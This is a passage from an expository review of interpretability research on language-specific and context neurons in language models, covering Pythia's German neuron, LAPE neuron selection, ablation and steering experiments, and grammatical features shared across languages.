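To see whether the models use such neurons, the researchers set one neuron at a time to zero at every token and measured the loss. In Pythia-70M, removing a single neuron raised the loss on French passages by 8% on average. Removing a context neuron hardly changed the loss on text from other contexts. This evidence is much stronger than the evidence for the "die" neurons.

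Removing one context neuron from the model with 6.9 billion parameters raised the loss by only 0.2%, an effect 40 times smaller than in the small model. The larger model has about 43 times as many neurons (524,288 against 12,288). The similarity between these ratios may be a coincidence. The paper's examples from the larger model are neurons for sources of text rather than for languages, so the two effects probably involve different kinds of context. But it would not be surprising if each neuron mattered less in a model with more of them.

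A language may get its own neuron even though phrases like "social security" share theirs. Gurnee and colleagues argue that sharing works best for features that are never active together, as with phrases. But "this is French" is true at every token of a French text, alongside everything else the model represents there. Evidence for a language also comes in degrees, so if another feature slightly activates a shared neuron, later layers could wrongly treat this as weak evidence of French.

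This seems to conflict with the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues, in which single neurons responded to mixtures of languages. The two findings may be compatible. Two languages rarely occur together, so sharing a neuron between them would cause less interference than sharing it between Arabic and a feature that is common in Arabic text. The main European languages are also likely to be more common in Pythia's training data than Arabic was in the one-layer model's, so a dedicated neuron for each would improve Pythia's predictions more than an Arabic neuron would have improved the one-layer model's.

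Labels such as "code neuron" and "French neuron" have exceptions. Many of the code neurons are inactive in comments, where programmers write notes in ordinary language. HTML and XML gave the lowest probing accuracy of the nine programming languages, probably because their files contain so much plain text. A "<" in HTML can therefore follow a long stretch of text with little sign that the file is HTML. The French neuron also fires on French names in English text. Gurnee and colleagues think each of these neurons has a single meaning, but warn that this is extremely hard to prove because a neuron could also respond to something too rare to appear in a sample.

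### The German neuron in Pythia-70M

In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) traced how one of these neurons affects the rest of the network. Gurnee and Nanda were co-authors, so the paper is a continuation of the earlier study rather than an independent check. The neuron is number 669 in the fourth of Pythia-70M's six layers. The paper calls it L3N669 because it counts layers from zero.

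The group collected 10,000 activations of each neuron on German text and 10,000 on English text, again from the European Parliament. They fitted a threshold on 16,000 of these and tested it on the other 4,000. L3N669 reached an F1 of 0.97, the highest of any neuron.

The result is less clear-cut than it sounds. The test compared German only with English, so a neuron that also fired on Dutch and Swedish would have scored just as well. The sample was also half German, which inflates specificity, as matched sentences would for "die". If misses and false alarms were equally common, L3N669's specificity would fall from 97% in this test to about 25% in a corpus where only 1% of the tokens are German. (Errors at single tokens matter less if later layers can average over several of them.)

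The researchers ablated the neuron by fixing it at its average activation on English text instead of at zero. This removes the information that the text is German but keeps any constant output that later layers might depend on. The loss on German text rose by more than 10%.

### Direct and indirect effects

A neuron can affect the prediction in two ways. Its direct effect goes through the residual stream to the next-token scores. Its indirect effect goes through later layers, which change their own outputs in response to the neuron's output. Only two layers follow L3N669, so its indirect effect must pass through them.

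Quirke and colleagues separated the two by running the model several times and copying activations from one run into another. In the table, "off" means fixed at the English average.

| What the run measures | The neuron's own output | Outputs of later layers |
|---|---|---|
| normal loss | on | as computed with the neuron on |
| total effect | off | as computed with the neuron off |
| direct effect | off | copied from the run with the neuron on |
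| indirect effect | on | copied from the run with the neuron off |

Each effect is the increase in loss over the normal run. The direct and indirect effects don't have to add up to the total effect, because the loss is not a linear function of the scores. The direct and indirect effects were both large on German text.

The researchers multiplied the neuron's output vector by the final matrix to find how much the neuron directly raises or lowers each token's score. They compared 188 common German tokens with 188 common English ones, excluding tokens common in both languages. The neuron strongly raised the scores of the German tokens and had almost no effect on the English ones.

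This is the additive rule from the discussion of " Frau", which raises German words equally after " die" and " und". The rule does not combine the word with the language, and the group found that combination in the indirect effect.

### German sequences that need the neuron

To find these combinations, Quirke and colleagues searched German text for places where turning the neuron off made the model's predictions much worse through its effect on later layers. They kept three-token sequences, or trigrams, that the model normally predicted well and for which this indirect effect was larger than the direct one. For instance, if the tokenizer splits "zum Beispiel" ("for example") into " zum", " Bei" and "spiel", the model has to predict "spiel" from the first two tokens.

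A real sentence might contain other clues to a trigram's ending, so the group also tested each trigram after 20 tokens drawn at random from the 100 most common in German. Together, these tokens are meaningless but clearly German. If the model still predicts the ending, it must be using the start of the trigram, perhaps together with the language.

In the final set of 189 trigrams, turning the neuron off more than doubled the loss, mostly through the indirect effect. Doubling the loss on a token squares its probability, so a probability of 80% would fall to 64%. The later layers evidently contain detectors that recognise the start of a common German sequence and predict its end, but they work fully only when the German neuron is active. The paper calls these contextual n-grams, where an n-gram is a sequence of $n$ tokens.

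The size of the effect is weak evidence about German sequences in general, because the researchers chose these trigrams on the basis that the neuron mattered for them. They make no claim about other sequences, and they are unsure whether the neuron has other uses they did not find. The 10% rise in loss better indicates the neuron's overall importance, at least for parliamentary German.

The paper's summary describes the detectors as late-layer neurons, but its discussion of related work adds that they are not aligned with single neurons, so each is presumably a pattern across several. In this model, then, a dedicated neuron represents the language, and overlapping patterns represent the many combinations of language and word sequence. If Pythia-70M also has a "die in German" feature, it may well be one of these patterns. The published trigrams are a good place to look for it, since their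 detectors combine particular tokens with German.

### How the circuit formed

Pythia's developers saved copies of the model throughout training, so Quirke and colleagues could repeat their measurements on earlier versions. They refer to each version by its checkpoint number.

| Checkpoint | What they found |
|---|---|
| around 10 | the model quickly improves at English, German and the trigrams, and many German neurons appear |
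| 10 to 15 | most of those neurons stop distinguishing German from English |
| 13 | L3N669 reaches an F1 of 0.9 |
| 20 | turning off L3N669 raises the loss on German text by 0.4% |
| 30 | L3N669 reaches an F1 of 0.97, and the trigrams start to depend on it |
| 100 | turning off L3N669 raises the loss on German text by over 10% |

Almost 2% of the model's neurons (229) had an F1 of at least 0.85 at some checkpoint. Most had no noticeable effect on the loss when turned off one at a time. A neuron can therefore detect German accurately without the model relying on it.

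Turning neurons off one at a time can also miss a function they share. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes six neurons that together help a model continue correctly after "an", where the next word should begin with a vowel sound. Removing any one of them had almost no effect, but removing all six changed the predictions drastically. Removing six random neurons left most predictions nearly the same. The short-lived German neurons might also have mattered as a group, which would help explain why training produced so many of them. Quirke and colleagues could not account for that number.

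The sudden improvement around checkpoint 10 may have more to do with the training procedure than with German. It coincided with Pythia's learning-rate warm-up, the common practice of gradually increasing the size of the training steps at the start of training. The paper leaves open whether the improvement would be as sudden without warm-up.

Soon after checkpoint 10, the model could already predict the trigrams, and turning off the German neuron barely affected those predictions. Over the rest of training, the model's loss on the trigrams improved only slightly, but it depended more and more on the neuron. Quirke and colleagues call this a second-order circuit because it connects two parts that had each formed earlier and already worked. It is puzzling that this connection formed, because training changes a model in ways that reduce the loss, and the connection did not seem to improve the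 predictions it affected.

They guess that the connection reduces interference between detectors that share neurons. An English phrase might partly activate the detector for "zum Beispiel" and slightly raise the score of "spiel". This can't happen in English text if the detector also requires the German neuron to be active. The 2023 study by Gurnee and colleagues illustrates the same principle with a hypothetical example, in which each of 100 neurons represents one feature of Python code and one of romance novels. Later layers use separate information about the context to determine which of the two is present.

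If this guess is right, the benefit would show up mainly outside the German trigrams, in text where the detectors no longer fire by mistake. The flat loss on the trigrams therefore doesn't count against it. A more direct test would be to switch the German neuron on in English text while removing its direct effect. If the guess is right, the later layers should start to predict German endings after English phrases, and the loss should rise.

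### Recurrence in other models

The German neuron could be an accident of one training run. Each run begins with random weights, set by a number called the seed, and a different seed might produce different neurons. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 small models that differed only in their seeds, and did the same for GPT-2 medium.

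They ran 100 million tokens through each model. For every neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each of the other four whose activations correlated most strongly with it, then averaged the four correlations. Searching for the strongest match produces some correlation by itself, so they subtracted the average they got after randomly mixing the activations within each layer of the other models. They called a neuron universal if the difference was above 0.5.

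Only about 1.3% of neurons in the medium model (1,253 of 98,304) and 4.2% in the small model were universal. A similar comparison for Pythia-160M gave 1.3%. The universal neurons were usually easy to interpret, and they included context neurons. One responded to medical text, and others to places in Canada, Japan or Latin America. Many of the context neurons were active throughout non-English text.

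So context neurons recur across seeds, at least in small models from before 2025. The evidence for individual languages is weaker, because a neuron for "not English" is much less specific than one for German. GPT-2's training data was mostly English, which may have left little reason to separate the other languages. The study also doesn't show what share of context neurons recur, because it looked for them only among universal neurons. None of the paper's neuron families combines a token with a language. But the automatic tests that sorted neurons into families covered tokens, grammar and sources of text separately, so they could easily have missed a neuron for "die" in German.

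Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the comparison for the small models at three points in training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.7% after 100,000 steps to 5.7% after 300,000, and more than 80% of the universal neurons at each point were still universal at the next. Most of the 229 German neurons, by contrast, soon disappeared. But the first measurement in this study came a quarter of the way through training, and any similar loss in these models would probably have happened long before then. The study doesn't report context neurons separately.

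Neurons in multilingual models may keep changing roles during training. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) followed BLOOM, a multilingual model, through training and looked for neurons that specialise in a concept such as "dwelling" in each language. It describes a shift from language-specific neurons to shared ones.

Larger and newer models seem to spread the representation of a language over more neurons. Arora and colleagues scored the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B by their contribution to a language task. The relevant neurons were scattered from early layers to the last one, and the strongest contributed only about 3%. The automatic description of one neuron in layer 27 groups "die" with the Dutch word "meeste" ("most") and the Spanish word "tienen" ("they have"), so this neuron doesn't cleanly detect one language.

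Groups of neurons still have specific effects. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) selected neurons by their activity in each language, then set groups of them to zero in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B. Removing a language's neurons raised perplexity mainly in that language, while removing random neurons had a negligible effect. This fits the small effect of single neurons in Pythia's largest model, since a model's performance in a language can depend on a group of neurons even when no single neuron matters much.

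## Do large multilingual models depend on language-specific neurons?

Large multilingual models seem to depend on language-specific neurons to write in a given language. When researchers switch off well under 1% of a model's neurons, chosen because they fire mostly in one language, the model gets much worse at writing that language and sometimes writes in another language instead. It is less clear whether the model's other abilities in the language, such as drawing conclusions from a text, also depend on these neurons.

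Most of this evidence comes from one method of choosing neurons, language activation probability entropy (LAPE). Tang, Luo and colleagues introduced it in *Language-Specific Neurons* (2024) and tested it on models that are now old, mainly Meta's LLaMA-2 and the multilingual BLOOM.

### How LAPE selects neurons

LAPE looks for neurons whose firing is concentrated in few languages. Tang and colleagues ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language through each model. For each neuron, they recorded the share of tokens in language $k$ on which its activation was above zero, its firing rate $p_k$. They then divided each rate by the sum of the neuron's rates in all languages and calculated the entropy of the result:

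$$q_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_l p_l} \qquad \text{LAPE} = -\sum_k q_k \ln q_k$$

Entropy measures how evenly a total is divided. It is zero if the neuron fires in only one language, and with four languages it can't exceed ln 4, or about 1.39 nats. Here are four invented neurons:

| Firing rates in four languages | Shares after normalisation | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.909, 0.030, 0.030, 0.030 | 0.40 |
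| 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 |
| 0.60, 0.60, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.484, 0.484, 0.016, 0.016 | 0.84 |
| 0.02, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

For the neuron in the top row, the rates add up to 0.66, so its main language has a share of 0.60/0.66 = 0.909. That language contributes 0.909 × 0.095 = 0.087 to the entropy, and each of the others contributes 0.030 × 3.497 = 0.106. The total is 0.40.

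Normalisation discards a neuron's overall firing rate, so a neuron that fired on three tokens in 100 million, all French, would have a perfect score. Tang and colleagues therefore require a neuron's firing rate in at least one language to exceed the 95th percentile of all firing rates in the model. *Language Arithmetics* (2025), which reuses the method, applies this filter before ranking the remaining neurons by entropy. The 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy count as language-specific, and each is assigned to every language in which its rate exceeds the threshold.

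Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* that the score also depends on which languages the researcher includes. If the neuron in the third row fires in French and Spanish, removing Spanish from the comparison lowers its entropy from 0.84 to 0.28 and makes it look specific to French. Tang and colleagues used English, Chinese, French, Spanish, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Japanese, so their results provide no direct evidence about German.

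### The number of neurons and their layers

The method selected about 23,000 of the 2.29 million neurons in the largest LLaMA-2 model, which has 70 billion parameters. Each language other than English had between 4,980 and 6,154 selected neurons, while English had only 836. These counts add up to about 34,500, so the average selected neuron belongs to 1.5 languages. About a quarter of the Chinese and Japanese neurons were the same, which the authors attribute to shared characters.

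Of the model's 80 layers, the second had about 7,000 of these neurons, layers 5 to 47 had about 100 each, and the last four had more than 1,000 each. Tang and colleagues suggest that the early layers convert each language into a shared form and the late layers convert that form back into words of the right language.

Not all models have the peak in the early layers. In the 7-billion-parameter version of BLOOM, the first 15 of 30 layers have almost no language-specific neurons, and the number rises steeply towards the end. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* found an early peak in LLaMA-2 but not in Llama 3.1, where the neurons were mostly in the upper layers. The tokenizer may be one reason, though this is a guess. LLaMA-2 has a vocabulary of only 32,000 tokens, which splits many non-English words into small pieces, so its early layers may have to join more pieces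 together. The models also differ in their training data, which was about 90% English for LLaMA-2 and 34% for BLOOM.

A layer with few language-specific neurons can still have plenty of information about the language, because the residual stream carries forward what earlier layers added. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, ran 400,000 sentences, each in Spanish, Portuguese and French, through Llama 3.2 1B. They averaged the vectors over each sentence and checked which language's overall average was closest. In layers 1, 8 and 16 of the model's 16, 98 to 99% of sentences were closest to their own language. The language is therefore still identifiable in the middle of the model, though this test can't show whether later layers use that information.

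### The effect of switching them off

Tang and colleagues set the neurons of one language at a time to zero and measured the change in perplexity on Wikipedia text in every language. In LLaMA-2 7B, perplexity rose mainly in the language whose neurons they had switched off. The same was true in BLOOM and three other models. Closely related languages were an exception. For example, switching off French neurons in the 70B model also affected Spanish.

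They also had the 70B model answer open questions in each language, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10. The table gives the grades for four of the languages.

| Neurons switched off | Chinese | French | Spanish | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 | 2.86 |
| random ones | 4.18 | 4.22 | 3.35 | 2.99 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 3.56 | 2.96 | 2.31 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.50 | 2.29 | 2.76 |
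| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.57 | 2.01 | 2.56 |
| Japanese | 3.21 | 3.69 | 3.07 | 1.84 |

Quality in each language fell most when that language's own neurons were removed, and removing random neurons made little difference. But French scored almost as low without the Spanish neurons (2.57) as without its own (2.50), so "language-specific" overstates how separate the neurons for these two languages are. Quality also fell somewhat in unrelated languages. Chinese dropped from 4.30 to 3.51 without the Spanish neurons, a much larger drop than removing random neurons caused.

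In one example, the model without its neurons for simplified Chinese answered a question about climbing Mount Everest partly in traditional Chinese characters and partly in English, and at one point put Latin letters in the middle of the mountain's Chinese name. The answer still described standing on the summit. The model had lost control over the language and script of its answer more than its understanding of the question.

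### What the score can say about a single token

LAPE averages a neuron's activity over all the tokens in a language, so its activity filter can exclude a neuron that responds only to German "die". Suppose "die" makes up 2% of German tokens and the neuron fires on all of them and on nothing else, as in the bottom row of the table of invented neurons. Its entropy is zero, which is the best possible score. But the filter would discard it in LLaMA-2 70B, where a neuron had to fire on at least 51.5% of the tokens in some language to qualify.

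The neurons that LAPE selects therefore fire on many tokens in a language, like the context neuron for German in Pythia. LAPE removes token-in-context neurons before ranking, so a study that uses it and reports none is not evidence against them. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) extends LAPE to sparse autoencoder features. Most of these features fire on few tokens, so a 95th-percentile minimum would be much lower than for neurons, and a "die in German" feature might pass it.

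LAPE can also misclassify a token-in-context neuron as a context neuron. A gated LLaMA neuron multiplies two sums, the first of which goes through an activation function, and LAPE uses only the result of that function. If this value is positive throughout German text, LAPE lists the neuron as German, even if the second sum keeps the neuron's output near zero everywhere except at " die".

The method would suit single tokens with a small change. One could calculate the firing rates only at occurrences of " die" in matched sentences like those proposed for testing the SoLU neurons, using the product of both sums.

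### Language, script or common tokens

A neuron that fires on most Hindi tokens may be responding only to the Devanagari script, like the Arabic-script feature in the one-layer model. In that case, it would not help the model tell whether a word like "die" is English or German.

In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested whether language-specific neurons respond to the language itself by rewriting the same sentences in Latin letters. If they did, nearly the same neurons should respond to both versions. The team used LAPE to find the neurons for each version and compared the two sets by their Jaccard similarity, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. In Llama 3.2 1B, the similarity was typically below 0.3 for languages that don't normally use Latin letters. Even removing the accents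 from romanised Hindi produced a largely different set. The neurons for romanised text also had almost no overlap with those for English. SAE features gave similar results, and the separation persisted in models with 8 and 9 billion parameters.

The group also shuffled the words within each sentence, which keeps the tokens but destroys the grammar, and this changed the selected neurons much less. For languages with a distinctive script, such as Chinese and Thai, the similarity was often above 0.7. The selection evidently depends much more on which tokens appear than on their order, which fits the weighted word counts that Gibson found in the first layer of GPT-2.

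But script can't be the whole explanation, because French, Spanish, Vietnamese and Indonesian all use Latin letters, and Tang and colleagues found separate, if overlapping, groups of neurons for them. The model may also process automatically romanised Hindi almost as a separate language because such text is rare in its training data. The safest reading is that these neurons respond to the tokens typical of a language in its usual spelling.

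Text that is correct in two languages would be a stricter test, because its tokens don't identify the language. Martins and Dunn collected 70 such strings for Spanish and Portuguese, including "Este documento será publicado esta semana" ("This document will be published this week"). Native speakers of both languages accepted them. In most layers of Llama 3.2 1B, the vectors for these strings were between the Spanish and Portuguese clusters. They were nearer to the Portuguese average in the first layers and moved towards the Spanish one from layer 4. So the model represents text as closer to one language even when it fits both, as it may for "die" at the start of a text. The experiment measured whole vectors rather than individual neurons. Running the same strings after a clearly Spanish or Portuguese sentence, and recording the LAPE neurons, would show whether those neurons respond to the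 context or only to the tokens.

### English neurons and negative activations

LAPE may find few English neurons because it counts a neuron as firing only when its activation is above zero. Negative activations can also carry information, as Kong and colleagues showed for grammar. Tang and colleagues instead suggest that LLaMA-2 needs few English neurons because English dominates its training data.

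*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares the full distribution of a neuron's activations in each language, including negative values. For each pair of languages, it measures the area that the two distributions share, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they never overlap. It then splits the languages into the two groups that overlap least, and selects the neuron if no language in one group overlaps much with any language in the other. This method would select a neuron whose activation is −0.25 in English and −0.05 in all other languages, even though that neuron never fires by LAPE's definition.

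In Llama 3.1 8B, the method found 2,972 single-language neurons, while LAPE selected 4,587 neurons. Replacing each neuron's activation with its average in the other languages raised the loss on Wikipedia text in the neurons' own language 4.9 times as much per neuron as it did with LAPE's selection. Some of this advantage comes from English. Replacing the activations of LAPE's English neurons had no measurable effect, while replacing those of the newly found ones raised the loss on English by 1.47 nats, which more than quadruples perplexity. This model therefore does have English-specific neurons, and many of them act through negative activations.

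Chinese, by contrast, had hardly any effective neurons to itself, because 93% of the neurons associated with it were also associated with other languages, most often Japanese. Replacing the activations of the 232 neurons for Chinese and Japanese together raised the loss by 1.24 nats in Chinese and 0.92 in Japanese. A method that searches only for neurons specific to one language would miss most of the neurons this model uses for Chinese.

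### Selecting neurons by their importance

In *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) selected neurons for each language by removing a neuron and measuring how much its layer's output vector changed. They kept the neuron if the change exceeded a threshold on every document in that language. They also defined neurons more broadly, as any row or column of a weight matrix, including those in attention.

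They applied this to two 7-billion-parameter chat models from 2023, Vicuna and Mistral, and tested them on summarising news in French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. They scored the summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary. Switching off about 0.13% of the neurons reduced Vicuna's average score from 26.6 to 0.37 and Mistral's from 25.8 to 0.21. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons made no difference.

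This collapse does not show that the neurons are language-specific, because the selection rule does not compare languages. A neuron needed to process any text would be selected for every language. The researchers found that neurons selected for every language made up only 0.02% of the total, and leaving these switched on barely reduced the damage to non-English reasoning in Mistral. They also measured overlap, the share of one language's neurons that were also selected for another. Overlap was higher within language families, and lower overall in BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM trained to follow instructions.

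Their results by layer are less clear evidence that these neurons are language-specific. In Vicuna's first eight layers, switching off the neurons for another language lowered the English score by only 0.5 points on XQuAD, a test of answering questions about a passage, while the other languages lost 7.9 on average. In the middle layers, switching off the "Spanish" neurons lowered the Spanish score by 27 points and the English score by 28. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the model solves tasks in English in those layers. A simpler possibility is that many of these neurons do general processing and were labeled Spanish only because the model also uses them for Spanish text.

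The two selection methods also disagree about English. LAPE finds the fewest language-specific neurons for English, while Zhao and colleagues infer from the limited overlap that it has the most. Their counts aren't comparable, because LAPE selects neurons that fire relatively often for a language and Zhao and colleagues select neurons that have large effects.

### The dispute over transfer

If a model's ability in a language depended on language-specific neurons, strengthening them might improve the model in languages where it is weak. Mondal and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral Nemo. They trained each model on a task in English and tested it in other languages, which is called cross-lingual transfer. During the test, they set the target language's neurons to a fixed value, such as their average activation on Wikipedia text in that language.

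The two tasks were XQuAD and XNLI. In XNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 with neurons chosen by LAPE. XNLI scores are accuracy, and XQuAD scores are F1, which here measures how much the model's answer overlaps with the correct one.

| Task and language | Neurons unchanged | Neurons at their average | Neurons at zero |
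|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI, Vietnamese | 80.5 | 79.5 | 79.8 |
| XNLI, Hindi | 75.0 | 75.2 | 74.4 |
| XNLI, Urdu | 70.0 | 70.4 | 68.5 |
| XQuAD, Vietnamese | 73.5 | 72.9 | 69.2 |
| XQuAD, Hindi | 64.1 | 65.5 | 49.9 |
| XQuAD, Chinese | 77.5 | 62.8 | 63.2 |

Setting the language-specific neurons to their average activation never improved XNLI accuracy by more than half a percentage point, and it made the Chinese answers on XQuAD much worse. Training only these neurons on the English task data didn't help either, and training randomly chosen neurons worked just as well.

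This result counts against the claim that raising the activity of a language's neurons adds ability in that language. It is weaker evidence that the neurons carry no such ability, because setting them to a fixed value erases the differences between tokens and so destroys information even as it raises their activity. Mondal and colleagues make a similar point and suggest that the neurons also contribute to the task itself.

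Setting the neurons to zero tests a different claim, that the model needs them to produce the language. Mondal and colleagues conclude that zeroing raises perplexity without greatly lowering task scores. This is true of XNLI, where the worst loss in Llama was 1.5 points, but not of XQuAD with LAPE neurons, where scores fell 14 points for Hindi in Llama and almost 30 for Vietnamese in Mistral Nemo. The difference between the tasks makes sense if the neurons matter most for output, since XNLI only requires the model to choose one of three labels, while XQuAD requires it to give words from a passage in the target language.

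Zhao and colleagues had reported gains from training language-specific neurons, which seems to contradict this. They trained Mistral's neurons for each language on 400 Wikipedia documents in that language, and average scores over four tasks rose:

| Neurons trained | Vietnamese | Thai | Arabic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 32.7 | 25.6 | 21.7 | 15.1 |
| random ones | 32.7 | 25.2 | 21.2 | 15.1 |
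| language-specific | 34.9 | 28.5 | 23.4 | 16.9 |

The two studies trained the neurons on different data. Mondal and colleagues used English task data, which contains nothing new about Hindi or Urdu, while Zhao and colleagues used text in the target language. Zhao and colleagues also selected neurons by importance and included attention, so their neurons may simply be good places to train a model. Their English results support this, since scores rose from 41.1 to 44.6 without any English training text, which is hard to explain if the trained neurons served only the other languages.

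### Culture neurons

Text in a language also tends to come from particular places, so a "Persian" neuron might respond to Iranian customs as well as to Persian words. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* tries to separate culture from language. Namazifard and Galke collected 85 million tokens of proverbs, survey statements, literature and other cultural material for six cultures, each associated with one language. They calculated the same entropy score across cultures, took the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores, and removed those that LAPE had already selected for the associated language.

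On average, 56.7% of the culture neurons remained after the subtraction. In Llama 3.1 8B, zeroing only these neurons had about 76% as much effect on the cultural texts as zeroing all the culture neurons. None of the remaining neurons belonged to all six cultures.

This shows that LAPE's list for a language is incomplete, but the remaining neurons may not represent culture. The language neurons were identified on Wikipedia, while the cultural texts included dialogue, poetry and dialect. A neuron for informal German would fire often on the German cultural texts and less often on Wikipedia, so it could remain after the language neurons are subtracted. Repeating the selection with informal texts on culturally neutral subjects would show how many of the culture neurons respond to style instead.

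### Neurons for programming languages

The same methods also work on program code. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) applied LAPE to programming languages in CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The minimum firing rates were 0.531 and 0.554, so the filter again excludes a neuron for "<" in Python, but not one that is active throughout Python code.

*Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) uses a score that combines how strongly a neuron is active with how much the loss would change if its activation changed. The researchers found some neurons that specialise in single programming languages and others that matter for code in general, and they confirmed the specialisation by ablation. The pattern of neurons also reflected how the programming languages are related, much as French and Spanish share neurons in LLaMA-2. This score would suit "<"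 better than LAPE if it were calculated only at that token, because it accounts for whether the neuron matters to the prediction.

### Steering the output language

Researchers can also use these neurons to make a model write in a chosen language. LLaMA-2 often answered non-English questions in English. Tang and colleagues raised the activation of the neurons for the question's language to their average in that language, and the share of answers in the right language rose from 40% to 99% for Indonesian and from 60% to 97% for Vietnamese. GPT-4 graded the new answers higher in five of the six languages and slightly lower in Vietnamese. Tang and colleagues also got a mostly Chinese answer to a Spanish question by switching off Spanish neurons and activating Chinese ones, though the answer began with the English word "Time".

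Steering also takes many neurons in newer models such as Llama 3.1 8B, where Arora and colleagues found no neuron that controls the output language by itself. They suggest that different neurons handle different parts of the task, such as producing words of one part of speech in one language. For instance, the description of one neuron in the last layer mentions Arabic grammatical forms and prefixes.

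*Neural FOXP2* (2026) aims to change a model's default language, the one it tends to start in before the content of the answer has much influence. *LangFIR* (2026) steers with SAE features that it finds using only text in the target language, whereas earlier methods usually needed parallel translations.

A much simpler method may work better than any of these selections. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark for comparing ways of steering the output language, and according to *LangFIR*, the difference of means was consistently the best method on it. This method subtracts the average residual stream vector in one set of texts from the average in another, then uses the result to push the model towards the target language. It doesn't require deciding which neurons are language-specific. Any change that moves the residual stream far enough in the same direction could have a similar effect, so successful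 steering with a set of neurons is weak evidence that those neurons function as a unit in the model.

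## Do separate detectors mean separate processing for each language?

A model that has one neuron for "die" in German and another for "die" in Afrikaans could still process both languages the same way afterward. Both neurons might add roughly the same information to the residual stream, such as "definite article, noun to follow", and a single set of later neurons could use it in either language. Alternatively, each detector could feed its own pathway, and the model would process the two languages separately until it chose the next token.

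The evidence favours a mixture of shared and separate processing. Many features for grammar and meaning in the middle layers are shared by several languages, while features near the input and output are more often specific to one. But most studies used words that are not ambiguous between languages, and the few experiments on words spelled the same in different languages did not trace how a model tells them apart.

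### The three-stage picture

Elhage and colleagues proposed a layout of this kind in the 2022 paper that described the "die" neurons. Early layers would turn tokens into fairly concrete concepts, such as the phrase "machine learning" or a word as used in one language. Middle layers would work with more abstract concepts, such as any clause that describes music. The last layers would turn concepts back into tokens.

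They called this a rough layout suggested by their observations, which came from the same unsystematic browsing that turned up the "die" neurons. A blog post, *an architectural change in transformers* (2022), quotes a passage in which they say the layout is mainly useful for predicting which features to expect in which layers. The layout also doesn't show whether languages share features in the middle layers, because a model could have one abstract feature for descriptions of music in German and another for the same thing in English.

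Two years later, *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) proposed another hypothesis, with four stages instead of three, based partly on measuring how much the output changes when one layer's contribution is set to zero. As in the earlier proposal, the first stage assembles tokens into coherent units. The later stages build features, combine predictions and sharpen the result.

### Shared grammar

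Languages often mark the same grammatical distinction with different words, so grammar is a good place to look for processing that languages share. German "die" marks the noun after it as feminine or plural, and Spanish "las" marks it as feminine and plural. A model could represent "plural" once for all languages or separately for each.

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for features shared across languages in two models from 2024, Llama 3 8B and Aya-23-8B. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream in the middle of each model, and a probe for each combination of grammatical concept and language, covering 23 languages. Then they estimated how much each feature influenced each probe and compared each probe's 32 most influential features across languages.

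Different languages shared up to half of their features for a concept. One feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that have grammatical gender. Removing every feature shared by at least two languages lowered the accuracy of Llama's probes to 61%, which is near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered it to 64%.

To test whether the model itself uses these features, the group had Llama translate sentences between English, French, German and Turkish while forcing a single shared feature to an unusual value. Raising a past-tense feature, for example, could turn a present-tense sentence into a past-tense translation. One feature was often enough to change the tense, number or gender, usually without changing the other two. For some concepts one feature was not enough, and the researchers had to pick the features by hand and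 tune the strength for each concept and language. Some features that had a large effect on a probe had less effect on what the model wrote.

Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, avoid sparse autoencoders, partly because these can find seemingly meaningful features even in untrained models. They instead train a single direction to control one grammatical choice. Take two sentences that differ only in "the man" and "the men", and let $b$ and $s$ be their residual stream vectors at the same place in the model. The intervention replaces $b$ with

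$$b + \big((s - b) \cdot a\big)\, a$$

where $a$ is a direction of length 1. This copies the second sentence's value along $a$ into the first and leaves everything at right angles to $a$ unchanged. With $b = (0.2, 0.7)$, $s = (0.9, 0.1)$ and $a = (1, 0)$, the result is $(0.9, 0.7)$. Training adjusts $a$ until the swap changes the model's preference from "is" to "are".

The researchers learned such directions in one language and applied them in others. They tested 15 languages and four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters on three constructions, which were verb agreement, the gender of pronouns, and questions such as "I know what she saw". The directions transferred to other languages far better than to the other constructions or to unrelated pairs of words. Transfer was stronger between languages with similar syntax, for every construction and at every position in the sentence. Language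 family predicted transfer less consistently.

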